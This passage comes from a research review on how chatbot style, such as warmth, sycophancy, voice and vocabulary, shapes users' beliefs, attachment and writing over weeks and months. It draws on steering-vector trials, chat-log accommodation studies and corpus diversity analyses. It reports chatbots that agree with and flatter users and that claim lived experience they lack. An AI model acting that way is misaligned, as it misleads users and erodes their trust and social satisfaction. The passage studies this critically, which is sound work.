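Some beliefs may change only after a person has seen the same pattern in many situations. A patient answer about tax shows the user how one chatbot handles tax, but several hundred patient answers about tax, recipes and a quarrel with a neighbour might change how much patience the user expects from anyone. A session on a single task can't cover that range of situations. *Mind the Style* suggests that people may need repeated exposure, a longer shared history or higher stakes before they adapt their style. Kirk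 and colleagues' longer trial compared one exposure with a month of exposure.

Participants in these experiments also have no contact with one another. If somebody leaves the picture game saying "mug", the researchers do not measure whether that person's friends pick up the word, or whether using it carries a social penalty. Hardly anyone in the game noticed the chatbot's vocabulary, but outside the laboratory one person who notices can tell others, who may then react against the style.

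Single-session experiments can also measure too soon, because some effects depend on what people find out later. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested indicators of high or low confidence on chatbot answers, including labels and percentages, and measured trust again after participants learned whether the answers were correct. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, a difference of *d* = 0.11. Wrong answers lowered trust by 1.42 points, while correct ones raised it by 0.45. The experiment would have missed these changes if it had ended before participants learned the truth. Outside an experiment, people may not discover a mistake until days later, if they discover it at all.

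Many participants have also had years of exposure before they arrive. In Yakura and colleagues' sample, 96% had already used a chatbot, which leaves only about 20 people who had not. For nearly everyone, then, an experiment can measure only what one more session adds. That may be enough to study an arbitrary choice between "mug" and "cup", but not warmth or hedging, which people may already have absorbed from ChatGPT. Recruiting only newcomers would not solve this, because adults who have never used a chatbot probably differ from chatbot users in other ways.

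### How a short study can exaggerate an effect

Measuring straight after the session can also make an effect look too large, because many effects are strongest then. The picture game repeatedly exposed people to the same nine words, with little other conversation to weaken the effect. In ordinary life, somebody might read "mug" in a chatbot's reply in the afternoon and hear "cup" from their family all evening.

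Repeated comparisons can also make style more noticeable. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw "sure" and "not sure" side by side over 40 answers, while each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one tone. A person whose chatbot always sounds confident has no such comparison, so the large effects in the first study may be a poor guide to the effects of a constant style.

Participants may also be unusually easy to sway because they know little about the subject. Many of Steyvers and colleagues' questions came from difficult exams. When participants chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. A plumber asking about a boiler would know more about the subject and could rely less on how confident the answer sounds.

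Short experiments are still better than long-run data at identifying causes. If a word becomes more common after ChatGPT appears, people may already have been adopting it and the chatbot may have followed them. That can't explain the results of the picture game, because the chatbot's word, "mug" or "cup", was chosen at random. Experiments can also test why an effect occurs by changing one condition at a time, as Li and colleagues did when they gave only some people feedback. In a year of ordinary use, feedback, topic and time spent with the chatbot vary together.

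Inviting the same people back would be a cheap way to learn more. Yakura and colleagues' estimate of the gap after the puzzles had a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 38 points. With the same precision, a test a week later would have about an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gap of four points, roughly a tenth of the original. Some participants would have to skip the first test, though, because saying "mug" aloud in that test is practice.

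## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

Several research groups have had the same people use a chatbot repeatedly over three or four weeks. They mostly measured how people felt about the chatbot, their friends and themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these trials, which used a chatbot with five settings from cold to warm.

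### A dial from cold to warm

The chatbot ran on the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Instead of subtracting one set of average activations from another, Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector. They had language models write dialogues and built about 16,000 examples from them. Each example paired a reply that sought a relationship with the user (*r*₊) with one that kept its distance (*r*₋). A program then searched for the vector *v* that best separated the pairs. With *h* for the activations at one middle layer, it calculated

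$$\Delta_s = \log\frac{P(r_+ \mid h+sv)}{P(r_+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{P(r_- \mid h+sv)}{P(r_- \mid h)}$$

where *s* is +1 if the program adds the vector and −1 if it subtracts it. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the friendly reply and halves that of the distant one, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. The training rewarded a high Δ for adding the vector and a low one for subtracting it, so the same vector works in both directions. In the trial, the researchers added −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 times the vector. At 0, Llama wrote in its usual style.

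Before the trial, 297 people tested the dial. They rated conversations on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and ranked replies written at different settings. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly from −1 to +1, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. This linearity means that a curve in a later result reflects how people respond to warmth, not unevenness in the dial.

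Steering also makes it harder for participants to leave their assigned condition. Someone who tires of a cold chatbot may ask it to talk like a close friend, and it will probably comply if only a prompt made it cold. In simulations, such requests shifted prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale and steered models by less than 0.25, though the steering settings were ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial. Unsteered Llama was about as easy to shift as the prompted models, so the main analysis compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

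### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one session. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised the chatbot's setting, whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 400 people had each setting. About 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between conditions.

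The outcomes followed different patterns over time. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold settings, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell at all settings, faster at warm ones |
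| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose at all settings, faster at warm ones |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 | Settled within the first week |

A study that stopped after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm chatbot. Ratings of the warm settings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Boredom with warmth therefore explains only about half of the narrowing of the gap, and the rest came from people getting used to the cold chatbot.

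The rise in sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, looks like the best candidate for a slow effect, but most of it came in the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks they were facing a weekend's break, but in the fourth they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Because that loss was larger, the increase may be a poor measure of how attachment had grown up to then.

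Participants' view of the chatbot as a friend shows no sign of building up slowly. By the retention formula, if 95% of each session's effect survived until the next, the effect after 20 sessions would be nearly three times the effect after five. If only half survived, the effect would reach 97% of its final size by the fifth session, which fits the result much better. Participants may also have been describing the chatbot without having changed themselves.

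Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in wellbeing between the warm and cold settings. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores. The difference between settings was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but very small average effects over a month. The subject of conversation did make a small difference, as people who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy.

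Engagement, attachment, friend ratings and interest in future AI companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of +0.5 and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort that people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest settings would have missed the peak. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, which is already about halfway from unsteered Llama to the +0.5 setting.

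Averages can hide people who respond unusually, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted trends to each participant's ratings. In 23% of participants, liking for the chatbot fell while sadness at parting rose, which they regard as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. The categories depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so somebody whose liking barely changed could count as a case. The rise in sadness in the final week would also have added people to this category.

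### One session or twenty

To find out what repetition adds, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes. About 87% of them answered another survey roughly a month later.

After four weeks of daily sessions, people with warm settings were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. They also believed more strongly that AI systems are really conscious, by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought they are not. Unlike the other effects, the effect on this belief kept growing up to the warmest setting. In the single-session study, the corresponding differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

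The conclusion is plausible, but forgetting could also explain the results, because the daily group answered these questions at the end of their last session and the other group answered them a month after their only session. If one session raised belief in AI consciousness by five points and the effect then halved every week, only about 0.3 points would remain after a month. The two studies could then have produced much the same results even if the other 19 sessions had only replaced what faded. Asking both groups immediately after their last session and again a month later would distinguish the effect of repetition from that of forgetting.

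Each study randomly assigned participants to a chatbot setting, so each estimate of the effect of warmth is sound. But people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so the two studies' participants may have differed, for example in their willingness to turn up every weekday for a month.

A test of behaviour matched the timing better. At the end of both the daily trial and the single session, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers. They could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. In the daily trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after the single session. The effect of the setting appeared only in the daily trial. Goodbyes were common at the coldest setting too, so they did not simply increase with warmth. Of the people who said goodbye at that setting, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards,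 compared with between 2% and 3.5% at the other settings.

### More than a tone of voice

"Warm" is shorthand for a broader change, because the vector's training examples favoured self-disclosure and claims of lived experience as well as humour, personality and expressions of emotion. "That must have been hard" and "I went through the same thing last year" are both warm replies, but the second is a false statement of fact when a chatbot writes it. Belief in AI consciousness is the outcome most likely to be affected by such claims. A person who reads about a chatbot's feelings every weekday for a month may come to believe some of what it wrote, whatever the tone.

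The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users and affirm them. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Most other benchmark scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's across the range used in the trial, so the warm settings probably did not cause the large loss of accuracy that warmth training has caused elsewhere. However, the model's agreement remains a serious alternative explanation for why participants felt understood. The policy conversations partly control for this, because the chatbot always argued for the policy, but the main estimates average them with conversations on the other subject.

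One finding suggests that a chatbot's manner alone can make it seem personalised. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with warm settings rated it 13 points more personalised than those with cold settings. Participants easily noticed when a chatbot did have memory, but memory had no effect on most outcomes.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot's whole manner affects how people regard it, and weaker evidence about tone. It provides even less evidence about how people write, because none of its main outcomes measures participants' own language. Transcripts of the more than 37,000 conversations that participants rated could be used for a first check of whether their messages drifted towards the chatbot's style. Participants also wrote a short reflection when the study ended. With about 730 people in each group, a comparison of those reflections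 could detect a difference between warm and cold of about *d* = 0.15. Any difference would be hard to interpret, though, because people describing a friendly chatbot will probably use friendlier words.

### Affirmation with the same instructions on tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran almost the reverse experiment. They gave three GPT-4o chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied how much each one affirmed the user's views. The sycophantic version supported the user, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

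The trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 US adults. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, while another group had none. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because they expected affirmation to differ most from neutral advice there. The effects could be smaller for the questions people usually ask.

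People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with others. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice, with a gap between the two sources 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). This shift appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, much like the friend ratings in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

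So a change in content can alter how people feel about their friends even when the instructions on tone stay the same. If a warm chatbot also agrees more, as the steered Llama did, the agreement alone could cause a fall in its users' social satisfaction.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not hold tone perfectly constant. Models tend to affirm people by default, so they used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. That step could easily have removed some warmth too, because a sentence like "You were right to put yourself first" both takes a side and sounds kind. The sycophantic chatbot's advice also focused more on the user's own interests and less on other people's. The trial is best read as a test of affirmation together with the advice and kindness that come with it.

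The result on social satisfaction also needs some caution because the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. Three of their four primary outcomes did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. The fourth was preference for advice from AI.

The proposed explanation is that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But only the choice of chatbot was randomised. Somebody who fell out with a friend during the trial would probably have felt both less understood and less satisfied, which would link the two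 measures even if the explanation were wrong.

Some of the change may happen without repeated use. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that being understood by a chosen confidant would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). The experiment did not measure whether the later conversation with the confidant was harder.

The two long trials differ in one result. Participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot rose slightly over three weeks with Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but fell over four weeks at every setting of Kirk and colleagues' Llama. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing policy, which gives a chatbot less to understand about them. The trials also used different models, and Kirk and colleagues' measure included feeling connected to the chatbot. The time course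 found in one trial may therefore not hold for chatbots in general.

### Voice, text and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied the chatbot's manner partly through sound. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with livelier intonation, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

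The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The revised conclusion is safer because the favourable results for voice in March came from comparisons that adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself had changed. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Adjusting for time therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which can create a difference where none exists. Comparing only the people who confide in a chatbot can have the same effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, reports a link between voice and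 better wellbeing that also depends on adjusting for time.

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Although the trial was randomised, this is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the five minutes the researchers asked of everybody. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier.

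Finding no effect is only modest evidence that manner does not matter. With about 327 people per group, the smallest reliably detectable effect is around *d* = 0.22 by the usual rule, though adjusting for people's starting scores improves on that. For dependence and problematic use, however, the starting scores were taken after a week with the chatbot. Adjusting for them would have largely removed any effect that was complete within that week, as the effect on friend ratings was in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

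The comparison between the two voices comes closest to isolating style, because comparing text with speech also changes the medium. But the instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as its intonation.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report another outcome from the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human, both or neither to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The shift therefore seems to have depended on subject matter, which is content. The trial assigned topics at random, but how personal a conversation became also depended on the user, so only the comparison between assigned topics is fully randomised.

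Such a shift may take less than a month. In two of Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people were randomly assigned to spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The gap could have faded by the next day, and people might have answered differently if the alternative had been a friend.

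### A companion or a word game

Everybody in Fang and colleagues' trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show the effect of using one. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the researchers acknowledge that this could reflect the season or holidays. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a group without a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companionship app, or playing word games.

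Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. With around 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or more, twice the size of the effect on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Replika also differs in nearly every way from the control activity, a word game, so an effect would not have shown that style was the cause.

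Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection at the start saw the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their relationships. Impact was measured as distance from neutral on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, so answers of 1 and 7 count equally. The measure also relies on people's own judgement of the chatbot's effect, and somebody who sees a mind in a chatbot may credit it with more influence. An experiment could test the proposed mechanism by randomly varying how human the same chatbot seems. Kirk and colleagues did something close to this with their dial and found no change in social health.

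### From a month to a year

Suppose a trial with a session every weekday finds an effect of *d* = 0.10 after 20 sessions. If every session adds the same amount, the result after a year depends on how much survives from one session to the next:

| Share surviving (ρ) | After 5 sessions | After 20 | After 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

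A large enough trial with weekly measurements could distinguish the top row from the other two. A month-long trial is therefore useful for finding effects that settle quickly, such as the effect on friend ratings. But no trial of the present size could distinguish a first-week effect of 0.04 from one of 0.03, even though the effects at the end of the year differ by a factor of three.

Later effects are hard to predict by extending a trial's trend. The engagement gap in Kirk and colleagues' study closed by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would reach zero in the seventh week, after which people would find the cold chatbot more engaging. But a curve that levels off at a gap of three points could look almost the same over 20 sessions, so the data give little reason to choose between the two projections.

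Researchers could learn more about how long effects last by measuring people again some time after the sessions end. In all these trials, the main measurements for people with repeated sessions stopped when the sessions did. Guingrich and Graziano did contact participants four weeks later, but to see how much they had kept using the chatbot or the word games. If half of an effect remained a month after the last session, a year of daily use could plausibly produce a much larger effect than a month. If nothing remained, an effect on unaided language or on friendships would probably be limited to people who kept using the chatbot.

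The exposure was also small, at twenty sessions of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. A heavy user might exceed that in a few days. Participants presumably kept using other chatbots in their own time. A lack of change in wellbeing after so little time with a warm Llama model is weak evidence about somebody who talks to a warm ChatGPT for an hour every evening.

The researchers also paid participants to turn up, so people who had tired of the chatbot mostly stayed in the trial. In ordinary life they could stop using it, while people who had grown attached to it could double their use. After a year, this composition effect might leave a warm chatbot with users who are much more attached to it than the original group had been.

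## Users' own messages over months

Chat logs record people who use a chatbot for their own reasons and can stop whenever they like. Researchers can follow one person through hundreds of conversations over many months. Because the logs include the chatbot's replies, researchers can also see how the chatbot wrote to each user. Much of the public research draws on WildChat, a collection of millions of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote.

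Chat logs have no comparison group, because everybody in them used the chatbot. If a user's messages grow longer over six months, the cause could be the chatbot's style, a new job or practice at getting good answers. Logs also leave out whatever people write elsewhere, and the messages in them are not always the user's own words. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found that in one WildChat sample the median user message had 18 tokens (roughly, words) but the average was 324, largely because some people pasted in very long texts.

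### How closely users match ChatGPT

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured accommodation in WildChat in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations in each. The main features were function words, such as articles, prepositions and negations, which people choose largely without thinking. The measure comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*. For a feature *t*, with *a* for a message and *b* for the reply to it, the convergence score is

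$$\text{Conv}(t) = P(b \text{ has } t \mid a \text{ has } t) - P(b \text{ has } t)$$

The score is the share of replies containing the feature when the message just before also contained it, minus the share of all replies containing it. Suppose a user sends ChatGPT 100 replies, and 40 of them contain a negation such as "not". ChatGPT's preceding message contained a negation in 50 cases, and 23 of the user's replies to those 50 messages did too. The score is 23/50 − 40/100 = 0.06.

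For English, Blevins compared these scores with two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of people asking for and giving help with the Ubuntu operating system.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
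| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users matched ChatGPT's function words about as much as people match one another's, while ChatGPT matched its users' about twice as strongly. ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages. The similarity between users and people talking to people did not hold for negation, where users scored 0.081 with ChatGPT and people hardly matched one another at all.

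The comparison is less exact than the table suggests, because the score depends on how common a feature is in the first place. The formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{Conv}(t) = P(a \text{ lacks } t)\,\bigl[P(b \text{ has } t \mid a \text{ has } t) - P(b \text{ has } t \mid a \text{ lacks } t)\bigr]$$

Suppose people are 20 percentage points more likely to use an article after a message that has one. Their score is 0.10 if half of their partner's messages have an article, but only 0.01 if 95% do. ChatGPT's replies tend to be much longer than users' messages, so more of them contain any given common word, and this lowers users' scores. Users may therefore adapt to ChatGPT more than the table implies, and the difference in message length may explain part of the gap between the two sides.

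Studies using other methods also find that models imitate strongly. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models take over one side of existing human dialogues. The models often matched the other speaker's message length and vocabulary more closely than the original human had. So when a user and a chatbot sound alike in a log, the chatbot may have done most of the adapting. A chatbot that mirrors its users also exposes them less to any style of its own.

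### Why matching is not lasting change

Convergence scores compare a user's replies with that user's own average, so they cannot detect a change in the average. For example, a user might hedge in 25% of all messages in January and in 30% of messages that follow a hedged chatbot reply. By December, those rates might be 45% and 50%. The score, which is the difference between the two rates, would be 0.05 in both months, although the user's hedging had nearly doubled.

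Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee designed the measure to find immediate reactions. In their film-script data, matching was always weaker in a character's second reply after a line than in the first. Scriptwriters are not chatbot users, but the result is a reason not to assume that matching lasts beyond the immediate reply.

Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in convergence scores as conversations went on. Steady matching can still add up, but only if retention from one reply to the next is high, which these scores don't measure.

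Chen and colleagues did find a gradual change within conversations. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, of at least five exchanges each, they compared every user message with the chatbot message before it and with a random chatbot message from another conversation. Over ten turns, users' messages grew more similar to the preceding chatbot message than to the random one, but only in their use of "I" words (*d* = 0.14) and "you" words (*d* = 0.22). Articles, prepositions, hedges and five other categories showed no such trend. The drift was clearest in open-ended conversations and absent from those about coding.

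Both pronoun changes have explanations other than copying. People also said "I" less as they went on in recorded telephone calls between strangers, so the decline may happen in any conversation, and the resemblance to GPT-4o, which rarely uses "I", may be a coincidence. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) suggests that "you" becomes more common because people open with an impersonal instruction and then start addressing the chatbot directly. But most of that rise came between the first and second messages, and Chen and colleagues' comparison starts with the second, so this shift can explain only part of their result. They leave open whether any of the drift lasts beyond the conversation.

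### Longer sentences from different people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had better data for following individuals. They studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the rest would be new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length. In a random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day, the increase over the same six months was about three times as large.

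Most of the larger increase was a composition effect. Suppose existing users write 10 words per sentence in April and 10.6 in September, and by September an equal number of newcomers write 13. The new average is

$$\frac{10.6 + 13}{2} = 11.8$$

The average has risen by 18%, although existing users changed by only 6%. If existing users had not changed at all, the average would still have risen by 15%.

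To check that newcomers were responsible, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who used Copilot on only one to four days by when they started. Later starters wrote longer sentences, in line with the overall trend. The end date may exaggerate this difference, because people who started in late September had little time to be active on more than four days. The later groups therefore probably include some future heavy users, who tend to write longer sentences from their first conversations. That effect would also come from differences between people rather than changes in how each person wrote.

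Changes in the mix of users can even reverse a trend. Moderately active Copilot users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the average across all conversations rose. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found a similar reversal on Reddit. Average comment length fell between 2007 and 2014, but among people who had joined in the same year it rose steadily after an initial drop. This can happen when a site keeps gaining newcomers who write shorter comments than its established users.

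*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts had fewer politeness markers such as "please", and the share that explicitly stated the requested action was 14.9 percentage points lower. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. That is plausible, but the two samples did not follow the same people, so the change could also have come from new users who write more tersely.

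A composition effect within one product does not rule out influence from chatbots in general. Someone who joined Copilot in September had had five more months to use ChatGPT or read AI-written text than someone who joined in April, and might have arrived with habits formed that way. But a change in what people wanted seems a more likely explanation. In the daily samples, requests to generate text rose from 6.1% of conversations to 11.6%, while simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Asking for a cover letter usually takes a longer sentence than asking for the capital of Peru. Changes in task could also explain some of the 6% to 10% change within individuals, and longer sentences alone are not evidence that people were copying Copilot.

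### Who is in WildChat

When Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, they found that its users were far from typical and most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their tasks and subjects. Even among the least active WildChat users, 22% of conversations were about creative writing and 14.5% about programming, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for the least active Copilot users. People who already write a lot may have firmer habits than most, or may have picked up more from chatbots before the logs begin.

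WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. A student who switches from home to library wifi counts as two users, and a family that shares a connection can count as one. These errors can hide a real change in an individual or create a false one.

In the full dataset, 39% of conversations begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent them. One such template, which sets up a character for a gaming group, accounts for about 200,000 conversations. A program that sends the same prompt every day would look like a person with very stable habits. Most of the templated traffic came after September 2024, so studies of earlier conversations largely avoid it.

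### Habits that form within five conversations

One of those earlier studies, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), covers about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users up to May 2024. It separates what people asked for from the reusable wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", the request is "write a Python program" and the wording is "please". The study uses only the first message of each conversation. Users write that message before seeing any reply in the conversation, so anything they have picked up from the chatbot must have lasted from an earlier one.

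Users' wording settled within three to five conversations. Among the 2,032 most regular users, the fitted curves imply that after 20 conversations a person had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of wording. Different users' wording stayed about 0.156 apart on a scale where identical texts score zero, while one user's successive messages were 0.08 to 0.11 apart. If ChatGPT were drawing everyone's prompts towards one style, the distance between users should have shrunk.

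That is evidence against prompts becoming more alike, but these users, like the people asking for directions in *Mind the Style*, had few chatbot requests to copy.

People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The first few conversations may have set the habit, but naturally polite people would produce the same pattern. The link was still strong in a regression that allowed for differences between users, but this cannot fully separate the two explanations because each person has only one set of first conversations. Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim.

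These habits could change. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording again varied about as much as a new user's. People also worded requests for emotional support differently from their other requests, and the difference was over 25% larger than for any other type of task. If a warm style affects people mainly in personal conversations, an average over all their prompts could easily hide the effect.

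### Resistance or a separate register

These findings may mean that people have settled writing habits which a chatbot's style hardly affects. Alternatively, people may use a separate register (a way of writing kept for one kind of situation) with machines, so that any change appears only when they write to other people. Someone might type "cheap trains leeds friday" to a chatbot all year while their emails to colleagues slowly became longer and warmer, and their chat log would not show the change.

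There is good evidence that people use a distinct register when writing to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared messages people sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots, using a language model to rate each message from 1 to 5 on several scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but were no clearer or more informative. The study did not randomly assign people to an agent or a chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, chatbots are usually polite, so people who were simply copying them should have written more politely to them than to human agents. Copying also should not have produced the decline in politeness that Šekrst and Karlić found between 2023 and 2025.

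The register people use with chatbots is probably related to their ordinary habits of conversation, since users matched ChatGPT's function words at roughly the rate people match one another's. Stable prompts also don't show that people resist influence. In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, participants kept using the chatbot's words for a few minutes after it had gone.

The register reading explains the prompts better because it accounts for their terseness as well as their stability, but it gives no reason to think that users' writing has changed elsewhere. The logs are fairly good evidence that people do not come to write to chatbots the way chatbots write to them, at least with the models of 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about how people write emails. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need messages that the same users sent to other people before they took up a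 chatbot and in the months after. If those messages moved towards the chatbot's style while the prompts stayed the same, the users' writing would have changed in a way that the prompts don't show. If neither moved, resistance would be the simpler explanation.

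## Loss of variety in written texts

Stories, news articles and scientific papers are public, and many date from well before ChatGPT, so researchers can check whether such writing has become more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, does this with more than 880,000 texts. The texts became more alike in one respect after ChatGPT's launch. But much of the change could come from text that chatbots wrote, which would be little evidence that people's own writing has changed.

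### Stories, local news and abstracts

Most of the texts are 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, 379,583 articles from the US local news network Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. The records run from January 2018 to November 2024, except those from Patch, which end in November 2023.

The researchers calculated five measures of complexity for each text. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of words that are distinct and the number that appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across texts, then averaged the five variances. A low average means the month's texts were similarly complex, though they could still differ in other ways, such as tone.

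To look for a change at ChatGPT's launch, the researchers fitted a line with a possible break:

$$V_m = b_0 + b_1 m + b_2 D_m + b_3 D_m(m-m_0) + e_m$$

Here *V* is the variance in month *m*, *m*₀ is the launch at the end of November 2022, and *D* is 0 before the launch and 1 after. The coefficient *b*₁ is the existing trend, *b*₂ is an immediate jump or drop, and *b*₃ is a lasting change in the slope.

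| Texts | Earlier trend | Immediate change | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |
| Patch articles | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |

The slope turned downwards in all three, though the change was only just significant for Patch (*p* = 0.049). The paper's discussion also describes an immediate drop, but only Patch has one. People took up chatbots gradually, so a sudden drop is odd, and a change in how Patch edited or published its articles that winter seems at least as likely a cause.

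The abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and afterwards they did so almost three times as fast. Chatbots could have caused the change, but if the decline in variance had been gradually speeding up all along, two straight lines fitted to meet at the launch date would also show a steeper slope afterwards.

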